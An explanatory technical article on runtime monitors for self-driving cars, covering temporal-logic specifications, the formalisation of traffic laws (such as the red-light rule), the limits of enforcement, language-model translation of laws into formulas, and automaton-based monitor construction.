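# Runtime monitors for learned autonomous systems: building them from behavioural rules and changing them after deployment

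## What a runtime monitor does and what it needs

A runtime monitor is a program that reads a running system's observations and reports whether the system has satisfied a stated property, violated it, or so far done neither. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that studies such programs, took its name from a 2001 workshop. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center built some of its early tools to check spacecraft and rover software.

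Engineers now use the same technique for systems with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. In a self-driving car, neural networks detect traffic lights and pedestrians in camera images, and in some designs a network also steers.

### Why checking before release falls short

An engineer who wants certainty before release might use model checking, which explores every possible execution of a model of the system. But the number of states in the model grows so fast with the size of the system that the method fails on large systems. Learning adds another difficulty. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, point out that a fielded system will probably meet situations it never met in training and will have to act anyway. They add that accuracy on a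 test set can mislead, because relying on it assumes that future data will resemble past data. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, stress that even a finished proof applies to the model and not to the actual car. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most public papers on cars driven by a single large network report better benchmark results but offer no formal guarantee.

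Road testing can take too long to show that autonomous vehicles are safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock estimated that the vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said Waymo's robotaxis were driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, a hundred billion miles would take more than 900 years. Each software update also makes it unclear how much the earlier miles still count.

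Model checking determines whether all executions of a system obey a rule, while a monitor checks a single execution, which is computationally easier. Leucker and Schallhart compare the two problems for nondeterministic finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of states. Deciding whether all of one automaton's behaviours are also behaviours of another is PSPACE-complete, while deciding whether an automaton accepts one given sequence is NLOGSPACE-complete, which puts it in a provably smaller class. A monitor also needs no model of the system, so it works on a black box such as a neural network. Leucker and Schallhart call keeping the monitor in the released product "testing forever". However, each verdict covers only the run that the monitor has read, and the monitor reports violations when the car is already on the road.

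### From a red light to a verdict

Suppose a car approaches a red light and its software records the following observations, one row at a time.

| Time | Distance to stop line | Speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 12 m/s | red |
| 2 s | 10 m | 8 m/s | red |
| 4 s | 2 m | 0 m/s | red |
| 7 s | 2 m | 0 m/s | green |
| 9 s | 2 m past | 4 m/s | green |

The time-ordered record is the *trace*. A *predicate* is a basic yes-or-no condition on one row, such as "the light is red", "the car is within 2 metres of the stop line" or "the car has passed the line". The *specification* states the required behaviour precisely, usually as a formula. This example uses a simple specification, that the car does not pass the line until the light turns green. An actual traffic law takes more care to formalise. The *verdict* is the monitor's output after each row.

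At 0, 2 and 4 seconds the verdict is "undecided", because the car might still cross the line on red. At 7 seconds the light turns green with the car behind the line, and the verdict becomes permanently "satisfied". If the car had crossed the line at 4 seconds, the verdict would have immediately and permanently become "violated". In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart state the general rule that the verdict is false if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the formula, true if every continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise. They argue that using only two verdicts would mislead, because it would not distinguish "no violation yet" from "no violation possible any more". Some monitors also return a number, called the robustness, that measures how narrowly a trace passed or failed.

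The word "until" in the example belongs to temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. Amir Pnueli introduced the best-known version, linear temporal logic, for computer programs in 1977. It describes only the order of events. Later logics, including signal temporal logic (STL), add time limits. STL also handles measured quantities such as speed.

| Operator | Without a time limit | With a time limit |
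|---|---|---|
| Always | The car always stays below 50 km/h. | For the next 3 seconds the car stays below 50 km/h. |
| Eventually | The car eventually stops. | The car stops within 5 seconds. |
| Until | The car stays stopped until the light turns green. | The car stays stopped until the light turns green, which happens within 90 seconds. |

Choosing the wrong operator can hide a violation. In the case that led NHTSA to investigate Waymo in October 2025, a robotaxi met a school bus that was letting children off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, past the extended crossing arm and stop sign. Its trace satisfies "the car eventually stops" but violates "the car stays stopped until the bus withdraws its stop sign", which is much closer to what a legislator intends.

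### Safety and liveness

Some rules are ones that a monitor can catch a system breaking, and others are not. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, drew the line formally. Let σ be an infinite execution, σᵢ its first i states, and P the set of executions that a rule allows. P is a *safety property* if

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

Whenever an execution breaks the rule, in other words, some finite beginning of it already settles the matter. "The car never passes the line on red" is a safety property, since the trace up to the moment of crossing is proof enough. P is a *liveness property* if

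for every finite beginning α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, with no deadline. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is an example. After three hours in a jam the car might still arrive, so no finite trace shows a violation.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and gave "until" as an example. The school-bus rule, which uses "until", splits into the safety property "the car does not move before the bus withdraws its sign" and the liveness property "the bus eventually withdraws its sign". Only the first is about the car, so engineers often want the weaker form of "until", which drops the second and lets the car wait for ever behind a broken-down bus without breaking the rule.

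Adding a time limit turns many liveness properties into safety properties. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* gives the example of access to a shared computer resource. A monitor can't detect a violation of "nobody waits forever", but "nobody waits longer than a set maximum" is a safety property, because a finite trace can contain a wait that is too long. Similarly, a monitor can check "after the light turns green, the car eventually moves off" if the rule is changed to "moves off within 10 seconds". Without the limit, if the rule applies anew at each green light, the monitor would return "undecided" for as long as it ran.

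Monitors can handle more than safety properties. A monitor for "the car eventually stops" can never report a violation, but it can report success as soon as the car stops. Bauer and colleagues show that the properties worth monitoring include all safety properties, all properties that a finite trace can confirm, and some that are neither.

### Where the monitor sits

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a common modular design for autonomous cars. A perception module turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, a planner computes a trajectory through them, and a controller converts the trajectory into braking, throttle and steering commands. A monitor can read the data passed from one stage to the next, or it can observe the car's resulting behaviour.

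The trace at the perception output consists of detected objects and signals. A monitor here can flag a traffic light that flips from red to green and back within a fifth of a second, or a pedestrian who disappears between two frames. The trace doesn't show what the car will do next. It also includes perception's mistakes, so a traffic light that the detector missed will be absent from the trace.

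A monitor that checks the planned trajectory can detect a hazard a few seconds ahead. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes earlier monitors that compare the plan with the predicted motion of surrounding road users and switch to a simpler, analysable fallback controller when they find a hazard. Such a monitor relies on those predictions and on the car following its plan, which it may not do. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example in which the planned path includes a sharp turn as the car merges into traffic beside a concrete barrier. To protect the steering gear, the controller limits how quickly it steers the wheels at low speed, so the car cannot follow the path and heads for the barrier. Each part worked as designed, and a monitor that checked only whether the planned path avoided the barrier would not have detected the problem.

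*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) places a guard at the control commands, the last point at which software can still change the outcome. The guard checks each proposed command against explicit traffic-safety rules and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe alternative. It also needs information about the scene, because a steering angle alone isn't enough to determine who has right of way.

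Traffic law applies to a car's final behaviour, so a monitor that reads the car's actual movements catches a violation whichever module caused it. However, it cannot identify that module, and it detects the violation too late to prevent it. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) put such a monitor in the trunk of the test cars at a Chinese national competition and checked 20 driving systems against traffic law. The two main failures were misunderstanding right of way and breaking road-marking rules, and experts confirmed the monitor's findings. The cars drove on real roads among virtual traffic, and the monitor received the virtual vehicles' trajectories directly. On an ordinary street, it would first have to perceive the other vehicles, which would introduce errors.

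An end-to-end design replaces the separate modules with one network that runs from sensor data to a trajectory or to steering and braking commands. This removes the interfaces between modules, including the ready-made list of detected objects, so a monitor can use only the network's input, output and internal activations, and the car's behaviour. The guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* works without retraining the network, but only on models that expose their scene signals. For other models, the monitor needs its own perception system, which adds expense and computing time but does not necessarily make the same mistakes as the network. Some recent networks, known as vision-language-action models, also write out their reasoning before they act. The monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* checks whether the trajectory matches the manoeuvre described in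 that text, but a match does not show that the manoeuvre was legal.

### Reporting, predicting and preventing

Runtime verification in the strict sense only detects and reports violations, without intervening in the system. That is enough for a fleet operator who wants to find faults in last night's logs, but it is of little use for the car at the red light.

A predictive monitor raises the alarm before the violation happens. *EvoEye* (2026) tests such a monitor against three established methods. Time-to-collision divides the gap to an obstacle by the closing speed, so a 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres a second leaves 2 seconds. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety applies fixed formal constraints to the car's motion. SelfOracle uses a neural network trained to reproduce familiar input, and treats a poor reproduction as a sign that trouble is coming.

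Prevention, or *runtime enforcement*, means changing the system's actions so that the specification holds. One way to do this is with a shield, a component that blocks or replaces only the actions that could lead to a violation. Prevention requires a correct prediction that comes early enough to act on. A car at 14 metres a second (about 50 km/h) that can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs 14 metres to stop, or 21 if half a second passes before the brakes act. With that delay, a correct warning 15 metres from the line comes too late for the car to stop before crossing it.

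Enforcement also has theoretical limits. Schneider proved that an enforcer that only watches a program's steps and halts it before a forbidden one can enforce only safety properties, and not all of those. Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine this result in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by distinguishing actions the enforcer can prevent from actions it can only observe. A car's enforcer can withhold throttle but cannot keep a pedestrian on the pavement, so a rule that depends on the pedestrian has to become a rule about the car's own speed and its distance from the pedestrian. Halting is harmless for most programs, but it may be dangerous for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

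### What a bound covers

*Bounding* the behaviour of a learned system means guaranteeing that its traces stay inside a stated set, whatever the learned component outputs. This is attractive because nobody has to understand the network. However, the guarantee covers only what the specification states and what the monitor can observe.

Waymo's recalls illustrate the first limit. In November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A flawless monitor for traffic lights would have reported nothing in either case. Adding a rule about closed lanes helps only if some predicate picks out the cones, barriers and signs that close a lane, which leads to the second limit. As *Runtime Verification* (Bollig,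 2026) explains in general terms, no monitor can tell a faulty run from a sound one if both produce the same observations. For example, when perception labels a red light green, running the light produces the same trace as a lawful crossing.

Meeting a bound also doesn't show that the system does its job. Schneider notes that forbidding more behaviour never breaks a safety property. A monitor that kept a car parked would therefore satisfy a rule against running red lights.

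Engineers write the rule first, because every later step depends on which predicates it needs, and then generate the monitor from the formula. Next they add prediction and choose a response, which depends on how much warning the prediction gives. They then look for unexpected behaviour that no rule describes, test the whole arrangement, and revise it after release. Waymo's school-bus fix shows why testing and revision matter. In December 2025 the company said it believed its recent software changes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the violations continued, as Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*; by November 2026 NHTSA was investigating again.

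## Turning a traffic law into a formula

Legislators write traffic laws for people, who use common sense to fill in whatever the text leaves out. For a monitor, engineers have to spell out every condition, including how close a car must be to a stop line before the rule about it applies. Published methods differ in detail, but most go through roughly these steps:

1. Select the provision, along with the court rulings and commentary that interpret it.
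2. Find the trigger (the situation in which the rule applies), the duty (what the driver must then do or avoid) and the exceptions.
3. Define a predicate for each condition, using only quantities that the monitor can observe.
4. Replace vague words with numbers, and record where each number came from.
5. Choose a logic that can express the timing, and write the formula.
6. Test the formula on traces that a lawyer would already know how to judge.

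*Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) reduces the process to logical analysis, formula-writing and the choice of thresholds. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich first restate each rule in precise ordinary language, so that lawyers can check it before anyone writes it as a formula.

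The choice of logic depends largely on timing. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is enough for a rule that a car must stop before crossing the line at a stop sign. If the car must first stand still for three seconds, the rule requires STL or metric temporal logic (MTL). MTL puts time limits on conditions that are either true or false.

### The red-light rule as a formula

Under Article 38(3) of the regulations that implement China's Road Traffic Safety Law, vehicles may not pass while the light is red. Vehicles turning right may pass if they do not hinder other vehicles or pedestrians. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, turned the article into a formula so that they could test driving systems against it in a simulator. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, used nearly the same formula to check a car's planned path while it drives. For vehicles that are not turning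 right, the later version is

□((red ∧ (D(stop line) < 2 ∨ D(junction) < 2) ∧ ¬right) → ◇[0,3] (speed < 0.5))

The square means "always", the diamond with its interval means "at some moment in the next 3 seconds", and D is the distance ahead in metres. So whenever the light is red and the car is within 2 metres of the stop line or junction and not turning right, its speed must fall below 0.5 m/s within 3 seconds.

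| Part of the formula | Origin |
|---|---|
| The light is red | Article 38(3) |
| The car is not turning right | Article 38(3) |
| Within 2 metres of the line or junction | The engineers |
| Speed below 0.5 m/s | The engineers |
| Within 3 seconds | The engineers |

The article of the traffic law contains no numbers. Sun and colleagues describe the 2 metres and the 3 seconds as configurable constants that make the law less vague. LawBreaker measures speed in km/h and REDriver in m/s, but both formulas use 0.5, so a "stopped" car may move at up to 0.14 m/s in LawBreaker and 0.5 m/s in REDriver.

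The formula also replaces the law's ban on passing with a requirement to slow down, and it places no condition on where the car ends up.

The second half of the formula covers right turns. If the light is red, the car is within 2 metres and turning right, and no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is within 20 metres ahead, then the car's speed must rise above 0.5 m/s within 2 seconds. This turns a permission into a requirement, so a cautious driver who waits for green violates the formula. The requirement has some use in testing, because Sun and colleagues also want to find cars that hesitate needlessly at junctions. But when a pedestrian with priority is in front of the car, these conditions are not met, and the formula places no requirement on a right-turning car.

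### Testing the formula on traces

Suppose a car is just inside the 2-metre zone, travelling at 5 m/s towards a red light, and brakes at a constant rate, stopping in 3 seconds. It travels 7.5 metres in that time. It crosses the line after about 0.4 seconds, still travelling at more than 4 m/s, and stops 5.5 metres past it. Its speed drops below 0.5 m/s at 2.7 seconds, so the trace satisfies the formula. The mistake doesn't show in the robustness value either, which is 0.5 for a stationary car on either side of the line.

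The missing condition is where the car must stop. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) gives an example red-light rule that requires the car to eventually stop "before the intersection".

The formula can also classify lawful driving as a violation. Suppose a car enters the 2-metre zone at 2 m/s on red, and the light turns green half a second later, when the car is still a metre short of the line. The car legally drives on, but the monitor reports a violation because the car's speed never fell below 0.5 m/s.

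The Munich group's rules for intersections suggest a repair. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, treat passing a stop line as an event, in which the line is in front of the car at one time step and no longer in front of it at the next. Their traffic-light rule forbids that event on red. To apply the idea here, let d be the distance from the front bumper to the line, positive before it and negative beyond it. (Where there is no line, d is the distance to the edge of the junction.) Then define

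cross = (d > 0) ∧ ○(d ≤ 0)

where ○ means "at the next observation". The whole provision, with its exception, becomes

□((red ∧ cross) → (right ∧ ¬PriorityV(20) ∧ ¬PriorityP(20)))

In REDriver, the predicates PriorityV(20) and PriorityP(20) mean that a vehicle or a pedestrian, respectively, has priority and is within 20 metres ahead. The formula therefore allows a car to cross on red only if it is turning right and nobody with priority is in that range. The formula no longer includes the 2 metres, the 0.5 m/s or the 3 seconds. It still includes the 20 metres, which makes it stricter than the law, since a car can often turn without hindering someone 20 metres away.

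| Trace | Lawful? | Original formula | Repaired formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 1 m before the line and waits for green | Yes | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Brakes late and stops 5.5 m past the line on red | No | Satisfied | Violated |
| Rolls up at 2 m/s and crosses just after the light turns green | Yes | Violated | Satisfied |
| Waits on red although it could turn right | Yes | Violated | Satisfied |
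| Turns right on red across a pedestrian with priority | No | Satisfied | Violated |

The details of the predicates still matter. In their experiments, Maierhofer and colleagues count a stop line as "in front" only when it is less than 1 metre away. A car that travels at 14 m/s and records ten observations a second moves 1.4 metres between observations, so it can cross the line without ever being observed within that metre. The repair therefore uses the sign of d instead. About 18% of the vehicles in their simulated traffic-light scenarios broke the rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late, and a position error of a few centimetres could make a car that stopped correctly appear to have done the same.

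### What researchers have formalised

In 2017, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, split the work into two parts that they call codification and concretisation. They first wrote part of Germany's overtaking law in LTL with abstract predicates, for example

□(begin-overtaking → safe-distance-to-rear)

They then defined each predicate mathematically, from the geometry of lanes and the physics of braking. Because these definitions are separate from the short formula, lawyers can discuss the formula while engineers argue about the geometry. They used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that their procedures for detecting an overtaking manoeuvre and checking a safe distance match the definitions. The proofs do not show that the definitions match the law.

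Under German law, an overtaking driver must return to the right-hand lane as soon as possible. Rizaldi and colleagues formalised this as "the car merges exactly when it is safe to return". A simulated run from an automated-driving controller failed the rule because the car did not merge at a moment when it was safe to return. The run passed when they weakened the rule to "the car merges only when it is safe to return", but a car that stays in the fast lane for the rest of its journey also satisfies that version. A time limit for returning would be a sensible compromise, and they point to signal temporal logic (STL) as a logic that could express one.

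Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, relaxed the same duty in the same way, but their set of LTL rules for dual carriageways is broader, and they tested it on recorded human driving. The Munich group used MTL, first for interstates (German motorways) and then for intersections, and drew on the legal text, court decisions and advice from lawyers.

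| Work | Logic | Rules formalised | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and colleagues | LTL, with predicates in higher-order logic | 3 on overtaking | One simulated run, which failed the merging rule |
| Esterle and colleagues | LTL | 6 for dual carriageways | Recorded German and Chinese merging traffic; about 1% and over 2% of vehicles broke the zipper-merge rule |
| Maierhofer and colleagues, interstates | MTL | 9 for interstates | Over 2,500 recorded vehicles; about 37% obeyed all 8 rules tested |
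| Maierhofer and colleagues, intersections | MTL | 5 for intersections | Two recorded German intersections; about 90% of vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule |
| Sun and colleagues, LawBreaker | Based on STL | 57 of 60 relevant Chinese rules | Simulation; the Apollo driving system broke 14 of 24 rules |

LawBreaker has by far the widest coverage. Of the 60 rules that constrain a car's behaviour, Sun and colleagues could express 57 as formulas, and their simulator could test 24. Most of the others needed map features that the simulator lacked, such as railway tracks. But a rule counts as expressible even if its formula differs substantially from the legal text, as in the red-light example. The Munich intersection rules are narrower and follow the law more closely, but they leave out pedestrians, cyclists and signals given by police officers. Waymo's November 2026 recall included failures involving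 such police signals.

Traffic recordings can reveal errors in the formulas as well as violations by drivers. Esterle and colleagues note that a violation rate near 100% would probably indicate an error in the formula. Lower rates are harder to interpret. In their data, about a quarter of lane changes left too little distance to the car behind. On the interstates, only 63% of vehicles kept a safe distance and 78% kept to the speed limit. People do tailgate and speed, but a threshold that is too strict would produce the same figures. Full compliance may also mean little. Every interstate vehicle obeyed the rules against stopping, U-turns and blocking the emergency lane, because the recordings contained none of the situations in which drivers break those rules.

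Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the previous section mentioned as a warning method, defines a safe distance and a form of right of way without reference to any country's statutes. Several groups have encoded it in STL. Maierhofer and colleagues object that it has no legal basis because it isn't derived from statutes, and a car could satisfy it throughout a journey and still break traffic laws. Esterle and colleagues add that it checks the car against only one other road user at a time. That is enough for following distance but not for a zipper merge, where cars from two lanes take turns, because the rule involves at least three cars.

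### Exceptions and conflicting rules

Esterle and colleagues handle exceptions by adding their negations to the trigger. German drivers may not pass other vehicles on the right, but the law makes exceptions for lanes that branch off, acceleration lanes, dense traffic, and built-up areas away from motorways. The rule becomes

□((¬diverging-lane ∧ ¬acceleration-lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ (¬built-up ∨ motorway)) → ¬pass-on-right)

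Without the inner brackets, the usual order of operations would make the ban apply on every motorway, even in dense traffic. Each exception also adds a new predicate, and the verdict can depend on how it is defined. Esterle and colleagues found no official figure for traffic density that a car could use, so they defined traffic as dense when at least eight other vehicles were within 20 metres.

Some exceptions depend on time. If another car cuts in, the monitored car can lose the safe distance it was keeping. Maierhofer and colleagues give the monitored car 3 seconds to restore the gap before they count a violation.

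Other conflicts come from the law itself. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let others in alternately. Esterle and colleagues point out that the law does not make the second rule an exception to the first, so the two contradict each other. A driver who is not let in may not force the merge, and after an accident the two drivers often share the blame. A monitor that applied both rules without exceptions could report a violation whichever driver went first.

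Often nobody foresees a conflict between rules. A car that meets a broken-down vehicle in its lane can stay in lane or make progress, but not both. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, argue that writing an exception for every such combination in advance is cumbersome and often intractable. They use *minimum-violation planning* instead, ranking the rules so that the planner picks the path that breaks the important ones least.

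They use a lexicographic ranking, which works like alphabetical order. Give each path a list of violation scores (v₁, v₂, …, vₙ), with the most important rule first. The better path is the one with the lower score at the first position where the lists differ. Suppose engineers rank avoiding collisions first, then returning to the lane, then making progress, then staying in the lane throughout, and score each violation 1:

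| Path | Collision | Return to lane | Progress | Stay in lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the vehicle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pass it and return | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass it and stay out | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Passing and returning ranks above waiting because progress is the first column where their scores differ, and passing and returning scores better there. If the engineers swapped the last two rules, the car would wait indefinitely.

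A common alternative is a weighted sum of the violations. Halder and colleagues object that good weights vary with the situation and take a lot of tuning. Their method also produces a single number, so they can use an ordinary optimiser, but it preserves the ranking of the rules. They round each violation score to one of a limited number of levels, then write the scores side by side in binary, with the highest-ranked rule first. Because of the rounding, a trivial difference in violating an important rule need not outweigh a large difference in violating a lesser one.

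*Rulebooks*, which Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019, don't require a complete ranking of the rules. Engineers can place "avoid collisions" above everything else and leave two lesser rules unranked relative to each other. This is useful when the law doesn't settle which of two duties prevails. Halder and colleagues note a drawback: some paths become incomparable. If the right-of-way and zipper-merge rules are unranked, and one path breaks only the first while another breaks only the second, neither path ranks above the other, but the planner still has to choose one.

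Courts sometimes settle such priorities. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) collects 20 rules from German court decisions about the solid white line. One forbids a driver to cross the line to identify an offender whose offence did no harm. Another allows properly stowed cargo to project over the line if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and does not endanger oncoming traffic. An engineer's ranking lacks a court's authority, so a monitor should still report violations of the lower-ranked rule, even when the planner made the right choice.

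### Vague words and legal judgement

A lawyer might object that any numerical threshold replaces the law with a different and cruder rule. Zin and colleagues explain that drafters deliberately choose terms such as "reasonable distance" and "due care" so that the law can adapt to circumstances nobody listed. Any fixed number will then be wrong in some situation that the drafters meant to leave to judgement.

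Maierhofer and colleagues reply that traffic rules are imprecise partly because courts have to decide cases with little evidence. An autonomous car records its surroundings and can measure what a witness could only estimate, so precise rules make sense for it. This answers part of the objection, but someone still has to decide how large the gap should have been, even when the records show how large it was.

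German drivers, for example, must keep enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. A standard formula for the minimum gap is

gap = v₁t + v₁²/(2a₁) − v₂²/(2a₂)

where v₁ and a₁ are the speed and maximum braking of the car behind, v₂ and a₂ are those of the car in front, and t is the reaction time. Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h). In their worked example, Rizaldi and colleagues assume a reaction time of 1 second and equal braking of 8 m/s², which gives 30 metres. The Munich interstate study assumes 0.3 seconds, with braking of 10 m/s² behind and 10.5 m/s² in front, which gives about 11 metres. Both groups have formalised the same legal duty, and a car 20 metres behind another would break one version and comfortably satisfy the other.

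Courts supply some numbers. German law requires an overtaking vehicle to be "substantially" faster than the one it passes, and a court ruling set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues applied that figure to passenger cars because they had no other. Some provisions have no obvious numerical threshold. Article 65 of the Chinese regulations requires drivers to obey the instructions of ferry staff, which Sun and colleagues found too vague to express in their formal language. German law also forbids drivers to impede traffic by going slowly "without good reason", but sensors can't measure whether a driver has a good reason.

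Still, whenever a car follows another vehicle, its software in effect treats the distance as sufficient, even if that judgement is implicit in a neural network. Writing the number down at least lets a lawyer dispute it. The objection is much stronger when the monitor's verdict is treated as a finding of guilt. A strict threshold is fine for a warning, but assigning blame requires a threshold with a legal source and a person to review borderline cases.

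### Translation by language models

Writing formulas by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. The model first has to find the provisions that apply. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* tested this step with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, which had to match 310 Chinese legal provisions to scenario tags such as "T-intersection". Without extra help, it found about 96% of the correct tags, but only about 19% of the tags it proposed were correct. It tended to add an intersection or crosswalk tag whenever a provision mentioned traffic lights. A short learned prompt for each tag raised the 19% to 76% and left the 96% almost unchanged. The model then had to derive driving requirements, and the same method raised its scores on that task by 37 to 38%. However, these scores measure similarity of wording and meaning to a reference text, so a missing "not" may barely change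 them.

Zin and colleagues tested how well GPT-4.1 could translate their 20 court-derived rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. When the prompt took the model through the roles in the sentence, the implied road scene and then the logic, it got 15 right by the researchers' own assessment. Two simpler approaches got 12 and 11, but with so few rules, this is weak evidence that the prompt helped. No approach captured the rule that a driver must not begin to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. One of the simpler approaches confused "and" with "or" in a rule about lane markings. The model often turned "safe distance" into a predicate of that name without specifying a number, and it did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules takes precedence. It also tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent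 prohibition, partly because Prolog has no temporal operators.

Temporal logic has proved harder, although the published tests use general text and mostly older or smaller models. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system whose LTL formulas were well-formed 93.7% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 27.8% of the time. The best general-purpose model in that comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five worked examples, reached 15.4%. That model dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. *LTLGuard* (2026) found a similar gap with the small model Mistral-7B. Grammar constraints and retrieved examples raised the share of valid formulas from 10% to 93%, but the share of correct ones rose only from 7% to 39%.

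A formula can pass automatic checks and still be wrong. A parser can confirm that it is well-formed, and a solver can confirm that at least one trace satisfies it and at least one does not. In the *NeuroNL2LTL* tests, 86.2% of outputs passed all three checks, about three times the share that were correct. *LTLGuard* used a stronger check, logical equivalence with a reference formula, but someone has to write the reference first.

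Equivalence checking can also fail when the model picks different names for the same predicates. For this reason, *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses another language model to judge whether each output that doesn't exactly match the reference has the same meaning. It compares six such judges with an audit by human experts. Expert reading also has limits. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people understand STL formulas.

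A law that nobody has formalised before has no reference formula to compare with. But a lawyer can rule on a handful of short traces, and engineers can run the formula on the same traces to see whether the verdicts match. The original red-light formula is well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, but it gives the wrong verdict on four of the five traces in the table above.

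## Generating a monitor from a formula

A formula specifies which traces satisfy a rule, but a car's computer needs a program that reads one observation at a time and updates its verdict. Engineers can write that program by hand for each rule, but if they generate it from the formula, one proof that the generator is correct covers every monitor it produces.

### From a formula to an automaton

Bauer and colleagues turn any LTL formula into a monitor with three verdicts: true, false and undecided. The monitor is a finite automaton that changes state each time it reads an observation. To choose a verdict, it has to know whether some continuation of the trace would satisfy the formula, and whether some continuation would violate it. The procedure builds one automaton for each question:

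1. Write down the formula φ and its negation ¬φ.
2. Build a Büchi automaton for each. A Büchi automaton reads infinite traces, and accepts a trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it.
3. In each automaton, mark every state from which it could still accept some continuation. These are the states that lead to a loop containing an accepting state.
4. Treat the marked states as the accepting states of an ordinary automaton for finite traces. The first automaton now accepts a finite trace exactly when some continuation satisfies φ, and the second when some continuation violates φ.
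5. Make both automata deterministic, so that each observation leads to exactly one next state. Each new state stands for the set of old states that the automaton could be in.
6. Run the two side by side as one machine. Label a combined state "false" if the automaton for φ rejects, "true" if the automaton for ¬φ rejects, and "undecided" if both accept. Then merge states that behave identically.

The two automata never both reject, because every infinite continuation either satisfies φ or violates it.

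For example, φ could be the rule that a car does not pass the stop line until the light turns green. While the car waits on red, both automata accept, so the verdict is undecided. If the car crosses first, the automaton for φ can no longer reach a marked state, and the verdict is false. If the light turns green first, the automaton for ¬φ can no longer reach a marked state, and the verdict is true. The finished monitor has three states and never leaves the "true" or "false" state after entering it.

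Step 2 can produce an automaton exponentially larger than the formula, and step 5 can make it exponentially larger again. For a formula of size n, the number of states in the monitor can grow like 2^(2ⁿ), which is already about 4 billion for n = 5. Some formulas need that many states in any deterministic monitor, so no construction avoids this growth for every formula. But a program can avoid the second exponential increase by skipping step 5 and storing the set of states that the nondeterministic automaton could currently be in, which it updates at each observation.

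Typical formulas produce monitors much smaller than the worst case. Bauer and colleagues ran their program, *LTL3 Tools*, on a standard collection of specifications from real software projects. For the 54 formulas that a monitor could usefully check, the number of states in the monitor was in the same range as the length of the formula.

### A deadline becomes a counter

The original red-light formula misstated the law, but its deadline is a useful example of a time limit in LTL. After the trigger (red light, car within 2 metres, not turning right), the speed must fall below 0.5 m/s within 3 seconds. If the car records its speed once a second, LTL can express this deadline as "at this sample or one of the next three".

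Each trigger creates an *obligation*, a duty with a time limit. The monitor keeps a counter of how many samples remain before the limit, with 0 meaning that no obligation is open. At each sample it applies these rules:

- If the speed is below 0.5 m/s, set the counter to 0.
- Otherwise, if the counter is 0 and the trigger holds, set it to 3.
- Otherwise, if the counter is 2 or 3, subtract 1.
- Otherwise, if the counter is 1, report a violation.

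Suppose two cars trigger the rule at 0 seconds:

| Time | Speed of car A | Counter | Speed of car B | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5 m/s | 3 | 5 m/s | 3 |
| 1 s | 4 m/s | 2 | 4 m/s | 2 |
| 2 s | 2 m/s | 1 | 2 m/s | 1 |
| 3 s | 0.3 m/s | 0 | 1 m/s | violation |

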